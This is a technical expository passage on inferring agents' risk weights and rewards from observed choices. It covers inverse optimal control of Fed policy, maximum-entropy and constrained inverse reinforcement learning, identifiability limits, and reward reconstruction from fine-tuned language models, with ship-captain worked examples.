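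Other economists fitted similar models to similar years and got very different weights. Ozlale (2002), in *Price Stability vs. Output Stability*, required the weights to sum to one. For 1979–1999 he estimated 0.43 on inflation, 0.21 on output and 0.36 on smoothing. Favero and Rovelli, whose estimates Dennis reports, assumed that the Fed looks only four quarters ahead. The next table puts all three sets of estimates on Dennis's scale, where inflation has a weight of one.

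| Study | Period | Output | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favero and Rovelli | 1980–1998 | 0.00125 | 0.0085 |
| Ozlale | 1979–1999 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Dennis | 1982–2000 | 2.94 | 4.52 |

The largest smoothing weight is more than 500 times the smallest. Dennis suggests that the short horizon may account for Favero and Rovelli's tiny weights, which fits the captain's arithmetic. He also points to differences in the sample years and the measure of the output gap. The standard errors don't reflect these differences, because a standard error describes how an estimate would vary between samples if the model were right, and these economists disagree about the model. Ozlale's standard errors for this period are all 0.025 or less.

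They do agree that something changed when Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. Ozlale estimates that the weight on output fell from 0.37 under Arthur Burns to 0.21 under Volcker, while the weight on inflation rose from 0.33 to 0.45. Dennis rejects a constant regime at the 1% level, but his estimate of the output weight barely changes between the two periods, and the obvious change is in the inflation target. Both may be describing the same event, because Ozlale fixes the inflation target at the sample average, so a lower target could only appear in his model as different weights. Salemi returned to the subject in *Econometric Policy Evaluation and Inverse Control* (2006), using a model in which households and firms look ahead. He also found two regimes, with far greater weight on inflation after 1980.

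Shapiro and Wilson (2021) provide a check that does not use the rule. They estimated the Fed's objective from the sentiment policymakers expressed in internal meetings. For 2000–2011 they found an implicit inflation target of about 1.5%, close to Dennis's figure for the preceding two decades. They also found that the Fed's loss depended strongly on output growth and the stock market, neither of which appears in Dennis's objective.

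### Inequalities, matched totals and maximum entropy

Inverse reinforcement learning drops the assumptions of linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Ng and Russell started from the fact that a policy is optimal if no single departure from it gives a better expected result. If the captain at the ice edge waits, the departure is to enter today. She expects 2 days of delay from waiting and 2 units of ice exposure from entering, so her choice to wait implies 2w ≥ 2, or w ≥ 1. If she had entered, the departure would have been to wait one day and then enter if the ice was still there. The expected total for that is 1 + ½·2w, compared with 2w for entering today, so her choice would have implied w ≤ 1.

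In general, let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted totals of the features, such as delay and ice exposure, when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the observed policy afterwards. If a* is the observed action, the weights w on the features must satisfy

w·[μ(s, a*) − μ(s, a)] ≥ 0

for every state and every alternative action. Because the inequalities are linear in the weights, a linear programme can search for weights that satisfy them, and Ng and Russell's preference for a wide margin over the alternatives becomes its objective.

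Abbeel and Ng aimed to reproduce the agent's performance rather than recover its true weights. Their method looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is negligible. This produces a policy, or a mixture of policies, whose feature totals match the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features and the weight vector has length at most one, the policy's reward differs from the expert's by no more than the distance between their feature totals. This bound holds whatever the true weights are, so it helps with imitation but not with estimating the weights. For example, captains with w = 1.5 and w = 5 both wait for clear water and have identical totals.

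Real agents are also inconsistent. If a captain waits on some mornings and enters on others in the same conditions, the inequalities allow only w = 1, the value at which she is indifferent. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, treats the inconsistency as information. Among all probability distributions over paths that match the observed feature totals, it selects the most random one. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the derivation. The probability of a path ξ with feature totals φ(ξ) is

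P(ξ) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the numerators over all possible paths. The log-probability of an observed path is w·φ(ξ) − log Z(w). As w changes, log Z(w) changes at a rate equal to the expected feature totals under the model. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

observed feature totals − expected feature totals

and the fit is complete when the two agree.

Suppose a captain can choose between an icy route, with 2 units of exposure and no delay, and an open route, with no exposure and 2 days of delay. Each day of delay costs 1, and each unit of exposure costs w, the risk weight. On ten voyages she takes the icy route twice, so her average exposure is 0.4. At w = 1 the routes cost the same, so the model's expected average exposure is 1.0. Raising w lowers the expected average, which matches the observed 0.4 at w = 1.69.

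That number depends on how random the analyst assumes her choices to be. In this model, multiplying every coefficient by the same factor above 1 makes her more likely to take the route with the lower weighted total, so setting the coefficient on delay to 1 also sets how random her choices are. If the analyst sets that coefficient to 2 instead, the fitted weight on exposure is 2.69, and a unit of exposure is worth 1.35 days of delay rather than 1.69.

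The formula for whole paths works when the agent controls everything. Where chance intervenes, as it does at the ice edge, it would give the captain credit for lucky weather. Later versions therefore model each action separately:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),  V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Here Q is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted V of the next state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) traces the same equations to economists' models of discrete choice, in which an agent is perfectly rational but its rewards include random shocks that the observer cannot see. If the captain waits on 80% of icy mornings, then exp(−1 + ½V − V) = 0.8, which gives V = −1.55. Entering has probability exp(−2w − V) = 0.2, so w = 1.58. Many rewards fit the same behaviour under these equations unless the analyst adds a normalisation.

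This approach is closely related to the suboptimality gap. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a version of the gap in which the best attainable reward includes a bonus for randomness. With unlimited data, minimising this gap is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the observed actions. With finite data, the equivalence still holds if the agent's actions fully determine the next state. If chance also affects the next state, the gap remains convex but the likelihood may not be, so the gap is safer to minimise.

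They also prove that, for rewards linear in the features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many trajectories. For risk weights, it matters that this measure of error largely discounts errors in directions that hardly affect behaviour, and that if the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the weights that fit best within that model.

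### Known reward, unknown constraint

Some agents avoid a hazard because a rule forbids it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as known and infers the constraint. The forward problem is then a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises expected total reward while keeping the expected total of some cost at or below a limit ε. In this literature, a soft constraint must hold only on average and a hard one on every trajectory.

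*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the structure that most of these algorithms share. A neural network gives each state-action pair a permission score between 0 and 1, and the cost is one minus that score. The algorithm then alternates between two loops.

1. The inner loop solves the forward problem under the current constraint. It improves the policy on reward − λ·cost, where λ is the multiplier. If the expected cost exceeds ε, it raises λ; if the cost is below ε, it lowers λ, though never below zero.
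2. The outer loop compares the resulting trajectories with the expert's. It raises the scores of what the expert did and lowers the scores of what the policy did, so that only the differences have a lasting effect. The update again has the form of observed minus expected.

If the policy gets more reward than the expert by visiting states the expert never visits, the scores of those states fall, and the next inner loop has to find a different policy. When the loops converge, λ is the shadow price of the inferred constraint.

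In a small example, three routes take 4, 6 and 7 hours, each hour costs 1, and the captain always takes the 6-hour route. With no constraint, the maximum-entropy model gives her choice a probability of 0.11. Forbidding the 4-hour route raises this to 0.73, an increase of 1.86 in the log-likelihood per voyage, which is good evidence for a ban. But forbidding the 7-hour route as well raises the probability to 1, a further gain of 0.31, although she has an obvious reason to avoid a slower route. The method's main weakness is that forbidding anything the expert never did improves the fit, so the analyst needs to set a minimum gain for adding a constraint.

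Scobee and Sastry took this route in 2020, adding forbidden states or actions one at a time in small discrete worlds with known dynamics. In 2021 Malik and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden items with a neural network, which let them handle continuous movements without a model of the dynamics. Both groups inferred hard constraints. Glazier and colleagues, also in 2021, inferred soft constraints in discrete worlds, treating them as penalties on the known reward. Their estimates are therefore the closest of the three to risk weights. They also returned a distribution over constraints instead of a single answer.

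As with the captain under the exposure cap, a penalty and a ban can lead to different behaviour when conditions change. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues point out that a penalty learned in one environment may fail to prevent a behaviour in another where it is better rewarded, while a learned ban still rules it out. It would therefore be wrong to infer a ban from the choices of a captain who weighs ice against delay.

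Their own contribution was to let the analyst choose a confidence level. Earlier methods that produced a distribution over constraints used its average, which can easily be looser than the true constraint. Their network instead outputs a distribution for each permission score, and an analyst who wants 70% confidence uses its 30th percentile. With few demonstrations, the distribution is wide, so the constraint is strict. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint and a higher reward, so a disappointing reward at the required confidence suggests that the analyst needs more data.

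The experiments covered five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks, and each was run 50 times. The robots had to stay on one side of a line. The driving tasks were built from recordings of human drivers. One required a gap of at least 20 metres, and the other a speed of at most 40 metres per second. At 70% confidence, the violation rate in training fell below 30% for four of the five robots. Every method did badly on the fifth, a pendulum task. In a walking task at 80% confidence, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations.

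These results support the method less directly than they seem to. The confidence level is the chance that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one, whereas the violation rate also depends on how well the policy has learned to obey the constraint. The method also assumes that the reward is known and that the experts never err. If the assumed reward overstates how much a captain values speed, her slowness will look like obedience to a rule.

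Shah and colleagues do not assume that the reward is known. They assume that several kinds of expert share the same hard constraints but weigh their objectives differently, and that the trajectories are not labelled by expert. Their algorithm estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each kind of expert, adjusts each kind's weights by the maximum-entropy gradient, and adds forbidden states as long as the gain in likelihood exceeds a threshold. In one grid world, ten trajectories came from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, and neither could cross water. The algorithm identified the water cells as forbidden and recovered each expert's main preference.

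It also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither expert had visited them. A higher threshold reduces such errors but can miss real constraints. The tested thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 2. In the three-route example, a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly forbid the 7-hour route, and a threshold of 2 would miss the ban on the 4-hour route.

On a five-by-five grid, Shah and colleagues' method had a mean squared error of 0.027 for the constraints, against 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method similar to Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for Malik and colleagues' method. For yes-or-no constraints, 0.027 amounts to less than one wrong cell in 25, and 0.25 to about six. Separating experts into kinds explains little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues repeated the exercise over 50 data sets, a version that assumed a single kind of expert had an error of 0.0267, against 0.0233 for the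 version with two, and the results varied between data sets by more than that difference. The user must supply the number of kinds in advance, and the algorithm infers only absolute prohibitions. If a captain usually avoids heavy ice but crosses it when she is late enough, the algorithm would treat her as free to enter every patch she has ever crossed, and would have to express her caution through the weights.

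## What choices can and cannot reveal

A risk weight is identifiable if, given the model, unlimited data would determine a single value for it. Many weights are not identifiable, and the software rarely warns the analyst, because a search for the best-fitting weight stops at one of several values that fit equally well. Recording more choices of the same kind does not help, and the remedy depends on why the weights are not unique.

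### Scale

Multiplying all of the captain's coefficients by the same positive constant changes none of her speeds, so an analyst can infer only the ratios between the coefficients. A captain with a coefficient of 1 on lateness and 1.5 on ice chooses the same speeds as one with coefficients of 2 and 3, so the analyst cannot tell from their speeds whether the second captain feels more strongly about both. An analyst who says that one captain cares more about ice than another can only mean that she accepts more lateness to avoid it.

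The analyst can use only one normalisation to set the scale of the weights by convention. If the coefficient on lateness is already fixed at 1, requiring the ice and whale weights to sum to 1 as well adds an assumption about the captain. That assumption is false for a captain whose weights are 1.5 and 0.5.

Inconsistent choices can reveal more than consistent ones about how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. If a captain always takes the same one of two routes, an observer learns which she prefers but not by how much. If she follows the maximum-entropy model, taking the preferred route 73% of the time implies a difference of 1 unit, and taking it 88% of the time implies a difference of 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for people who compare pairs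 of trajectories. The result requires the analyst to know the form and amount of the noise in the choices. If the captain is twice as consistent as the analyst assumes, 73% implies a difference of only half a unit.

### Hazards that move together

Suppose the captain's speed in knots is v = 12 − a·x − b·y, where x measures ice, y measures whales, and a and b are the two weights. Where x = 1 and y = 2, she does 8 knots, so a + 2b = 4. Where x = 2 and y = 4, she does 4 knots, so 2a + 4b = 8, which is the same equation doubled. If y is always twice x, any number of crossings will determine only the sum a + 2b, not a and b separately.

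A crossing with a different mix of x and y determines both weights. If she does 7 knots where x = 2 and y = 1, then 2a + b = 5, and the only solution that also fits the earlier crossings is a = 2 and b = 1. The table shows the predictions for three pairs of weights.

| Weights | x = 1, y = 2 | x = 2, y = 4 | x = 2, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 0 | 8 knots | 4 knots | 4 knots |
| a = 2, b = 1 | 8 knots | 4 knots | 7 knots |
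| a = 0, b = 2 | 8 knots | 4 knots | 10 knots |

The first two columns also show that predictions can be right even when the weights are not identifiable. An analyst can use any row to forecast speeds where whales and ice keep their usual proportion, but not to learn which hazard the captain cares about or how she would sail if the whales moved elsewhere.

Hazards that almost move together cause a subtler problem. If the second crossing instead had x = 2 and y = 4.1, the captain should do 3.9 knots, and in principle the two crossings would identify both weights. But if the log recorded 3.8 knots, the solution would be a = 0 and b = 2, so an error of a tenth of a knot would double the weight on whales and remove the weight on ice. The same error on the crossing with x = 2 and y = 1 would only move a to 2.07 and b to 0.97.

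A standard measure of this fragility is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the equations. Roughly, it compares how strongly the speeds respond to changes in the weights in the most and least informative directions. The ratio is 3 for the well-chosen pair of crossings and about 258 for the poor one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recommend a similar check for sequences of actions, since analysts always estimate an agent's behaviour with some error.

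For sequences, an analyst can work out which sets of weights will be indistinguishable before seeing any choices. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when the loss is flat in the direction from one to the other. These flat directions depend only on the environment and the chosen features, not on the true weights. In the maximum-entropy model of routes, for example, suppose every route has twice as much whale exposure as ice exposure. Raising the ice weight by 2 and lowering the whale weight by 1 then leaves the cost of every route unchanged, so no record of the captain's routes can show which weights are hers.

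### Penalty or hard limit

The captain with a risk weight of 1.5 and the captain who caps her exposure, r·v, at 18 both do 9 knots where r = 2. Where r = 3, the first does 7.5 knots and the second does 6.

With several grades of ice, a cap is easy to tell from a penalty by comparing exposure instead of speed. The cap holds exposure at 18 at both r = 2 and r = 3, while under the penalty it rises from 18 to 22.5. A captain who has both a weight and a cap is a little harder to identify. If her weight is 1 and her cap is 18, she sails at 11 knots where r = 1, at 9 where r = 2 and at 6 where r = 3. Her speeds in the two heavier grades match those of a captain with only a cap, but at r = 1 the cap is slack, so her speed there reveals the weight.

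If the conditions never change, an agent's choices cannot reveal whether she faces a hard limit or a penalty. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this for sequences of actions by an agent whose choices are partly random, as in the maximum-entropy model. Such an agent behaves the same under a hard limit as she would with no limit and a penalty equal to the limit's Lagrange multiplier.

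One of their examples has only two actions, which we can treat as two routes. Suppose the icy route is worth 2 units more to the captain than the open one. Under the maximum-entropy model she would take it on 88% of voyages, but the company allows it on no more than 75%. An analyst who doesn't know about this rule infers an advantage of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10 units. The missing 0.90 is the multiplier on the rule. The wrong figure reproduces her behaviour perfectly while the rule lasts, but when the company drops it, the analyst will still predict 75% instead of 88%.

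Even an analyst who knows about the rule learns only that her advantage is at least 1.10, because any advantage that large would put her at the limit. To learn more, the analyst needs voyages on which the rule does not constrain her choice.

### Reward shaping

Agents that act in sequence raise a further difficulty, which affects even an observer who knows exactly how often they take each action in each state. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called a potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

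γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is reward shaping. The potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against the potential that it loses on leaving, so the total changes only by the potential of the starting state. The agent cannot affect where it started, so its best policy stays the same.

Shaping can reverse the apparent sign of a risk weight. Suppose a captain starts in open water with a daily discount factor of 0.9. Her reward is −1 for each day she stays in ice and 0 for entering or leaving it. If the potential is −20 in ice and 0 in open water, the shaped reward is +1 for each day she stays in ice, −18 for entering and +20 for leaving.

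If she enters, stays one day and then leaves, the original total is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The shaped total is −18 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 20, which is also −0.9. The totals are equal for every other voyage too. An analyst who looked only at the daily figure would say the first captain dislikes ice and the second enjoys it, although they make identical choices.

Cao and colleagues worked out how much freedom shaping leaves. Their agent follows the maximum-entropy model, with a known number τ that measures how random its choices are. Pick any value v(s) for each state. Then the reward

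R(s, a) = τ·log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ·(expected v of the next state)

makes the observed choice probabilities P optimal, and no other kind of reward does. There is therefore one free number per state. With 100 states and four actions, the analyst has 400 rewards to find. The choice probabilities supply only 300 independent facts, because they must sum to one in each state, and the other 100 numbers could be anything.

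An agent that always takes its best action reveals even less, because changing its reward does not change its choices if the same action remains best.

### Two environments or two discount factors

A choice depends on the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the observer sees only their combined effect, not how much each contributed. Changing the balance between the two makes it possible to separate them.

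Suppose an icy shortcut carries a risk penalty of c today and gets the ship home early, which brings a benefit of B tomorrow. In the maximum-entropy model with τ = 1, the log-odds that a captain takes it are −c + γB, where γ is the captain's discount factor. A captain with γ = 0.9 takes it 69% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.8. The values c = 1 and B = 2 fit this choice rate, and so do c = 10 and B = 12. A second captain has the same c and B but γ = 0.5, and she takes the shortcut half the time, so −c + 0.5B = 0. Only c = 1 and B = 2 fit both captains.

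Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share the same reward but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their choices identify the reward up to an added constant. Choices can't determine the constant, because adding one to the reward doesn't change them. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same wrong reward.

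*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check the condition by calculation. The unknowns are the values of the n states in each of the two environments, 2n in all. The analyst writes down the linear equations that connect them and counts how many are independent. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this number, known as the rank, is 2n − 1. In 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. Two versions of a 100-state grid that differed only in how often a move went astray also passed the test, as did a single version with two discount factors.

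A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can change the count by making dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin of safety. With four actions, discount factors of 0.9 and an error of up to 0.01 in each estimated transition matrix, the second-smallest singular value has to exceed about 0.025 before the analyst can trust the result.

An analyst who can choose the environments freely needs very few of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Amin and Singh, shows that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds a fixed number of environments. Because their agent does not randomise, the scale of its reward remains undetermined. Amin and Singh treat this as a superficial matter of how the reward is written down, unlike the ambiguity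 that new environments remove.

These results assume that the agents share one reward, which is a strong assumption about two captains. Rolland and colleagues suggest following a single agent while its environment changes. A captain who sails the same waters in June and October provides such evidence, as long as her weights stay the same and she adapts to the season.

### Weather, and why known features help

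Rolland and colleagues show that if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, no number of environments can identify the full reward. Weather is an example. An analyst could add a penalty of 5 to a ship captain's reward function for every stormy day, wherever the ship is and however fast it sails. The captain cannot make storms rarer, so the penalty changes none of her choices.

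For the same reason, the charge affects neither her choices nor any prediction of them, as long as storms remain outside her control. In a simulated 400-state grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues never recovered the true reward. But after observing four experts under different winds, they recovered one that was good enough to plan perfectly under any other distribution of winds.

Restricting the form of the reward can remove even this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues also studied a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, so the test requires a rank of 799, but the rank was 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. With this assumption, the enlarged system had a rank of 803, equal to the number of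 unknowns, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

Estimating risk weights is usually a problem of this second kind, because the analyst names the risks in advance. If the only ice feature is the number of days in ice, the model cannot express the shaped reward that made the captain seem to enjoy ice, because that reward needs a penalty for entering ice and a bonus for leaving it. An analyst who adds entries and exits as features, perhaps to make the model more realistic, reintroduces the ambiguity.

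Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a similar test for agents under hard limits. It requires that no combination of the features can reproduce either a shaping term or the limited quantity. A captain with both a weight and a cap on ice exposure fails this test, because the feature and the capped quantity are the same. The weight can then be isolated only from observations in which the cap is slack.

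### Using an inferred reward somewhere new

Some ambiguity is harmless if the analyst only wants to reproduce the agent's behaviour in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues count a kind of data as good enough for a given use if every change to the reward that would leave the data the same would also leave the result the same. Most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment that produced them.

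Applying inferred risk weights in a new environment is harder. Suppose a captain enters ice that has an even chance of breaking up around her. An analyst might assign a penalty of 2 whatever happens, or a penalty of 0 if the ice breaks up and 4 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is 2 either way, so both versions predict the same choices. In a warmer season, with a 90% chance of break-up, the expected penalty is still 2 under the first version but only 0.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, because wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, a reward that fits the old data perfectly may take any expected value.

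The theorems about two environments avoid the difficulty by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action. In the captain's case, this means that entering ice is equally bad for her in every season, however likely the ice is to break up. The assumption is reasonable if she minds being in ice, but wrong if she minds only getting stuck.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper shows that an inferred reward is certain to give the right policy under all nearby transition probabilities and every possible constraint only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Their 2024 paper, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works from finite data and shows that a reward learned from two experts in sufficiently different environments transfers to any transition probabilities, while one learned from a single expert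 transfers only when those probabilities change slightly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this approach by evaluating a reward by its worst performance across a set of environments.

An observer may also be able to ask questions. Skalse and colleagues show that a person's noisy comparisons of short trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible step, which rules out shaping. Shaping remains possible if the person compares only whole voyages from the starting port, because the potentials cancel along the way. So a captain's answer to "would you rather spend a day in this ice or a day in that storm?" can reveal more about her reward than her ranking of two complete routes. The result again depends on unlimited answers and a correct model of the noise.

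### Choosing one answer from many

Without new environments or extra questions, the analyst has to report a range of answers or pick one by some rule. Several recent papers propose such rules, and how a reader interprets the result matters.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, first estimate the agent's choice probabilities and then use a least-squares criterion to select one of the rewards compatible with them. They note that other rewards remain compatible. They also prove error bounds, but these limit the estimate's distance from the selected reward, which may itself be far from the true one.

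For the captain with two hazards, the solution with the smallest sum of squares from a + 2b = 4 alone is a = 0.8 and b = 1.6. More crossings would make these estimates more precise, but the true weights are 2 and 1. Where x = 2 and y = 1, the selected weights predict a speed of 8.8 knots instead of 7.

Even without ambiguity, there is a limit to how fast an estimate can improve with more data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, when actions fully determine the next state and the model is correct, no method can make the squared error shrink faster than in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of trajectories. The best known method nearly reaches this limit. A model with twice as many risk weights therefore needs about twice as many trajectories to reach the same total error.

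Other rules rely on an assumption about what rewards are usually like. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents whose reward may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because every time step adds its own free numbers. They prove that one of their methods always finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes. It starts at the end of the record, extends a single fixed reward backwards for as long as it fits, and begins a new one where it stops fitting. For a captain's season, the method would find an account in which her weights changed least often, which will be wrong if she actually adjusts them a little every week.

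Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into those that pick any reward compatible with the observed choices, those that guard against the worst compatible reward, and those that average over all compatible rewards. They prefer to average. Methods of the first kind often fail in a new environment, and those of the second can be too cautious and hard to compute.

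Averaging over rewards requires deciding how much each should count, and counting them equally can favour an action just because it leads to more options. Suppose a captain can turn back or go on, and if she goes on she must choose between an icy route and a route past whales. An analyst who draws the rewards of the three outcomes independently from the same range gives turning back a probability of one third and going on two thirds, before seeing any evidence. Lazzati and Metelli correct for this by weighting rewards so that each policy the expert might follow starts out equally likely. They then show that the average policy is best for the average reward, and give a formula for that reward.

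### Preferences or mistakes

All the theorems so far assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns its goals into actions: it minimises its cost either exactly or with a known amount of randomness. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what an analyst can infer without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which is any procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. The analyst has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

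For a captain who always sails at 12 − 1.5r knots, each row of the table is a possible explanation.

| How she decides | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She picks the best speed for her aims | Punctuality and safety, with a risk weight of 1.5 |
| She picks the worst speed for her aims | To be late and in danger |
| She slows by 1.5 knots per grade out of habit | Anything, or nothing |
| She treats every hazard as twice its true size | Punctuality and safety, with a risk weight of 0.75 |

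All four give the same speed in every kind of ice, so observing the captain in new environments does not help tell them apart. More generally, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The last row involves the captain's beliefs, which need separate treatment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not work either. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

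If running a planner on a reward produces the behaviour, then a program for the pair, plus a short instruction to run the planner on the reward, is also a program for the behaviour. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

With a few extra lines, the shortest program that produces the agent's behaviour becomes either a planner that ignores its reward and always acts this way, or a reward for doing exactly what the agent does, which a perfect planner then maximises. Both explanations are absurd as accounts of what a person wants, but they are almost as simple as any explanation can be. The true explanation might well be longer, because it also has to specify which of the agent's habits are mistakes. Reversing the sign of the reward in the true explanation, and making the planner choose the worst action instead of the best, produces the same behaviour and adds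 only a few lines.

The "few lines" are the weakest point of the argument for small examples. The captain's rule is only one line long, so a few more lines matter, and a preference for simplicity could rule out the second row of the table. A program describing all of a human being's behaviour would be enormous, so the extra lines would be negligible.

Any row can be used to predict the captain's speeds, but the choice of row matters when acting on her behalf. An autopilot built on the first row would sail at 12 − 1.5r knots, as she does. One built on the last row would correct her supposed mistake and sail at 12 − 0.75r knots, which is faster wherever there is ice, and dangerously fast if that row is wrong.

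Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about what counts as a preference, which observation alone cannot supply, but that fairly simple assumptions might be enough. Most of the replies rely on such assumptions. The work on identifiability, for example, fixes the planner in advance. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not follow their idealised model, though their results extend beyond the maximum-entropy planner to a wider class of randomised planners.

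Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks in which the reward is already known, as Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019. A captain could use a simulator whose rules set the risk weight at 1. If she slows by 2 knots per grade there instead of 1 knot, she apparently treats hazards as twice their size. Her slowing of 1.5 knots per grade at sea would then imply a weight of 0.75. This would support the last row of the table, provided she makes the same mistake in the simulator as at sea.

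A third option is to ask the captain, but her answers are behaviour too, so the analyst must assume that she understands the question and tries to answer truthfully. Her answers help because they let the analyst rely on this assumption instead of assuming that she always picks the perfect speed, which most people would find harder to accept. Sensitivity tests can examine how far a wrong model of behaviour could distort a weight.

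### Reconstructing the training objectives of language models

Nobody can compare a reward inferred from a person's choices with that person's true reward. Language models allow a partial check, because their developers often know the reward used to train them. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Jared Joselowitz and colleagues took language models of several sizes that had been fine-tuned to avoid toxic text, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from what the models wrote. The best inferred reward predicted human preferences with 80.4% accuracy. New models trained on inferred rewards did about as well on toxicity tests as models trained in the original way, or better.

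The accuracy figure shows that the inferred reward usually ranks a pair of texts correctly. It does not show that the reward is the right size or that it would correctly rank unfamiliar kinds of text, because many different rewards rank the same texts in the same order. The researchers noted this ambiguity.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), by Matthieu Bou and colleagues, represents the ambiguity explicitly, using a Bayesian method to infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. On a language model fine-tuned to reduce toxicity, the distribution narrowed as the researchers added evidence in successive rounds, and it helped flag prompts on which the inferred reward was unreliable. Training with the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward.

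That last test cannot distinguish the true reward from one that differs only by shaping, because both lead to the same best policy in the training environment. A narrow distribution also needs careful interpretation, because more text from the same model cannot narrow it in a direction that has no effect on the text. Any certainty in that direction comes from the starting assumptions.

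## Separating the weight on a risk from risk aversion and belief

A captain who slows down for ice may mind an accident more than other captains do, think one is more likely, or dislike the uncertainty itself. Any of these can lead to the same speeds, and so to the same inferred risk weight.

Different combinations of harm and probability can produce the same weight of 1.5. Suppose each unit of exposure, r·v, adds p to the chance of a collision with ice, and a collision does harm H, measured in the same units as lateness. For a captain who minimises her average loss, the collision term is p·H·r·v, so w = p·H. A harm of 150 at a probability of 0.01 gives 1.5, and so does a harm of 50 at a probability of 0.03. Because p and H multiply the same exposure on every crossing, a better mix of ice and whales does not help to separate them.

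The third explanation needs a way of valuing uncertain losses other than by their average.

### Valuing an uncertain loss

In expected utility theory, the agent converts each possible loss L into a disutility D(L) and minimises the average disutility. If D curves upwards, she is risk-averse. With D(L) = L + L²/25, a certain loss of 10 has a disutility of 14, while an even chance of losing 20 has an average disutility of 18, although the average loss is 10 in both cases. If the captain applies D to collisions and counts lateness as before, D(H) replaces H in her forward problem. A collision with a loss of 50 has a disutility of 150, so at p = 0.01 her weight is again 1.5.

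Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst third. At 9 knots where r = 2, exposure is 18, so with p = 0.01 the chance of a collision is 0.18. If a collision costs 50, the ordinary average loss is 9. Collisions make up 54% of the worst third of outcomes, so their average loss is 27, three times as much. A captain who minimises her lateness penalty plus this CVaR has a weight of 3 × 0.01 × 50 = 1.5.

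CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, which obey four rules. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, state them as follows:

- A cost that is no higher than another in every outcome is no riskier.
- Adding a certain amount to a cost adds that amount to its risk.
- Doubling a cost in every outcome doubles its risk.
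- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

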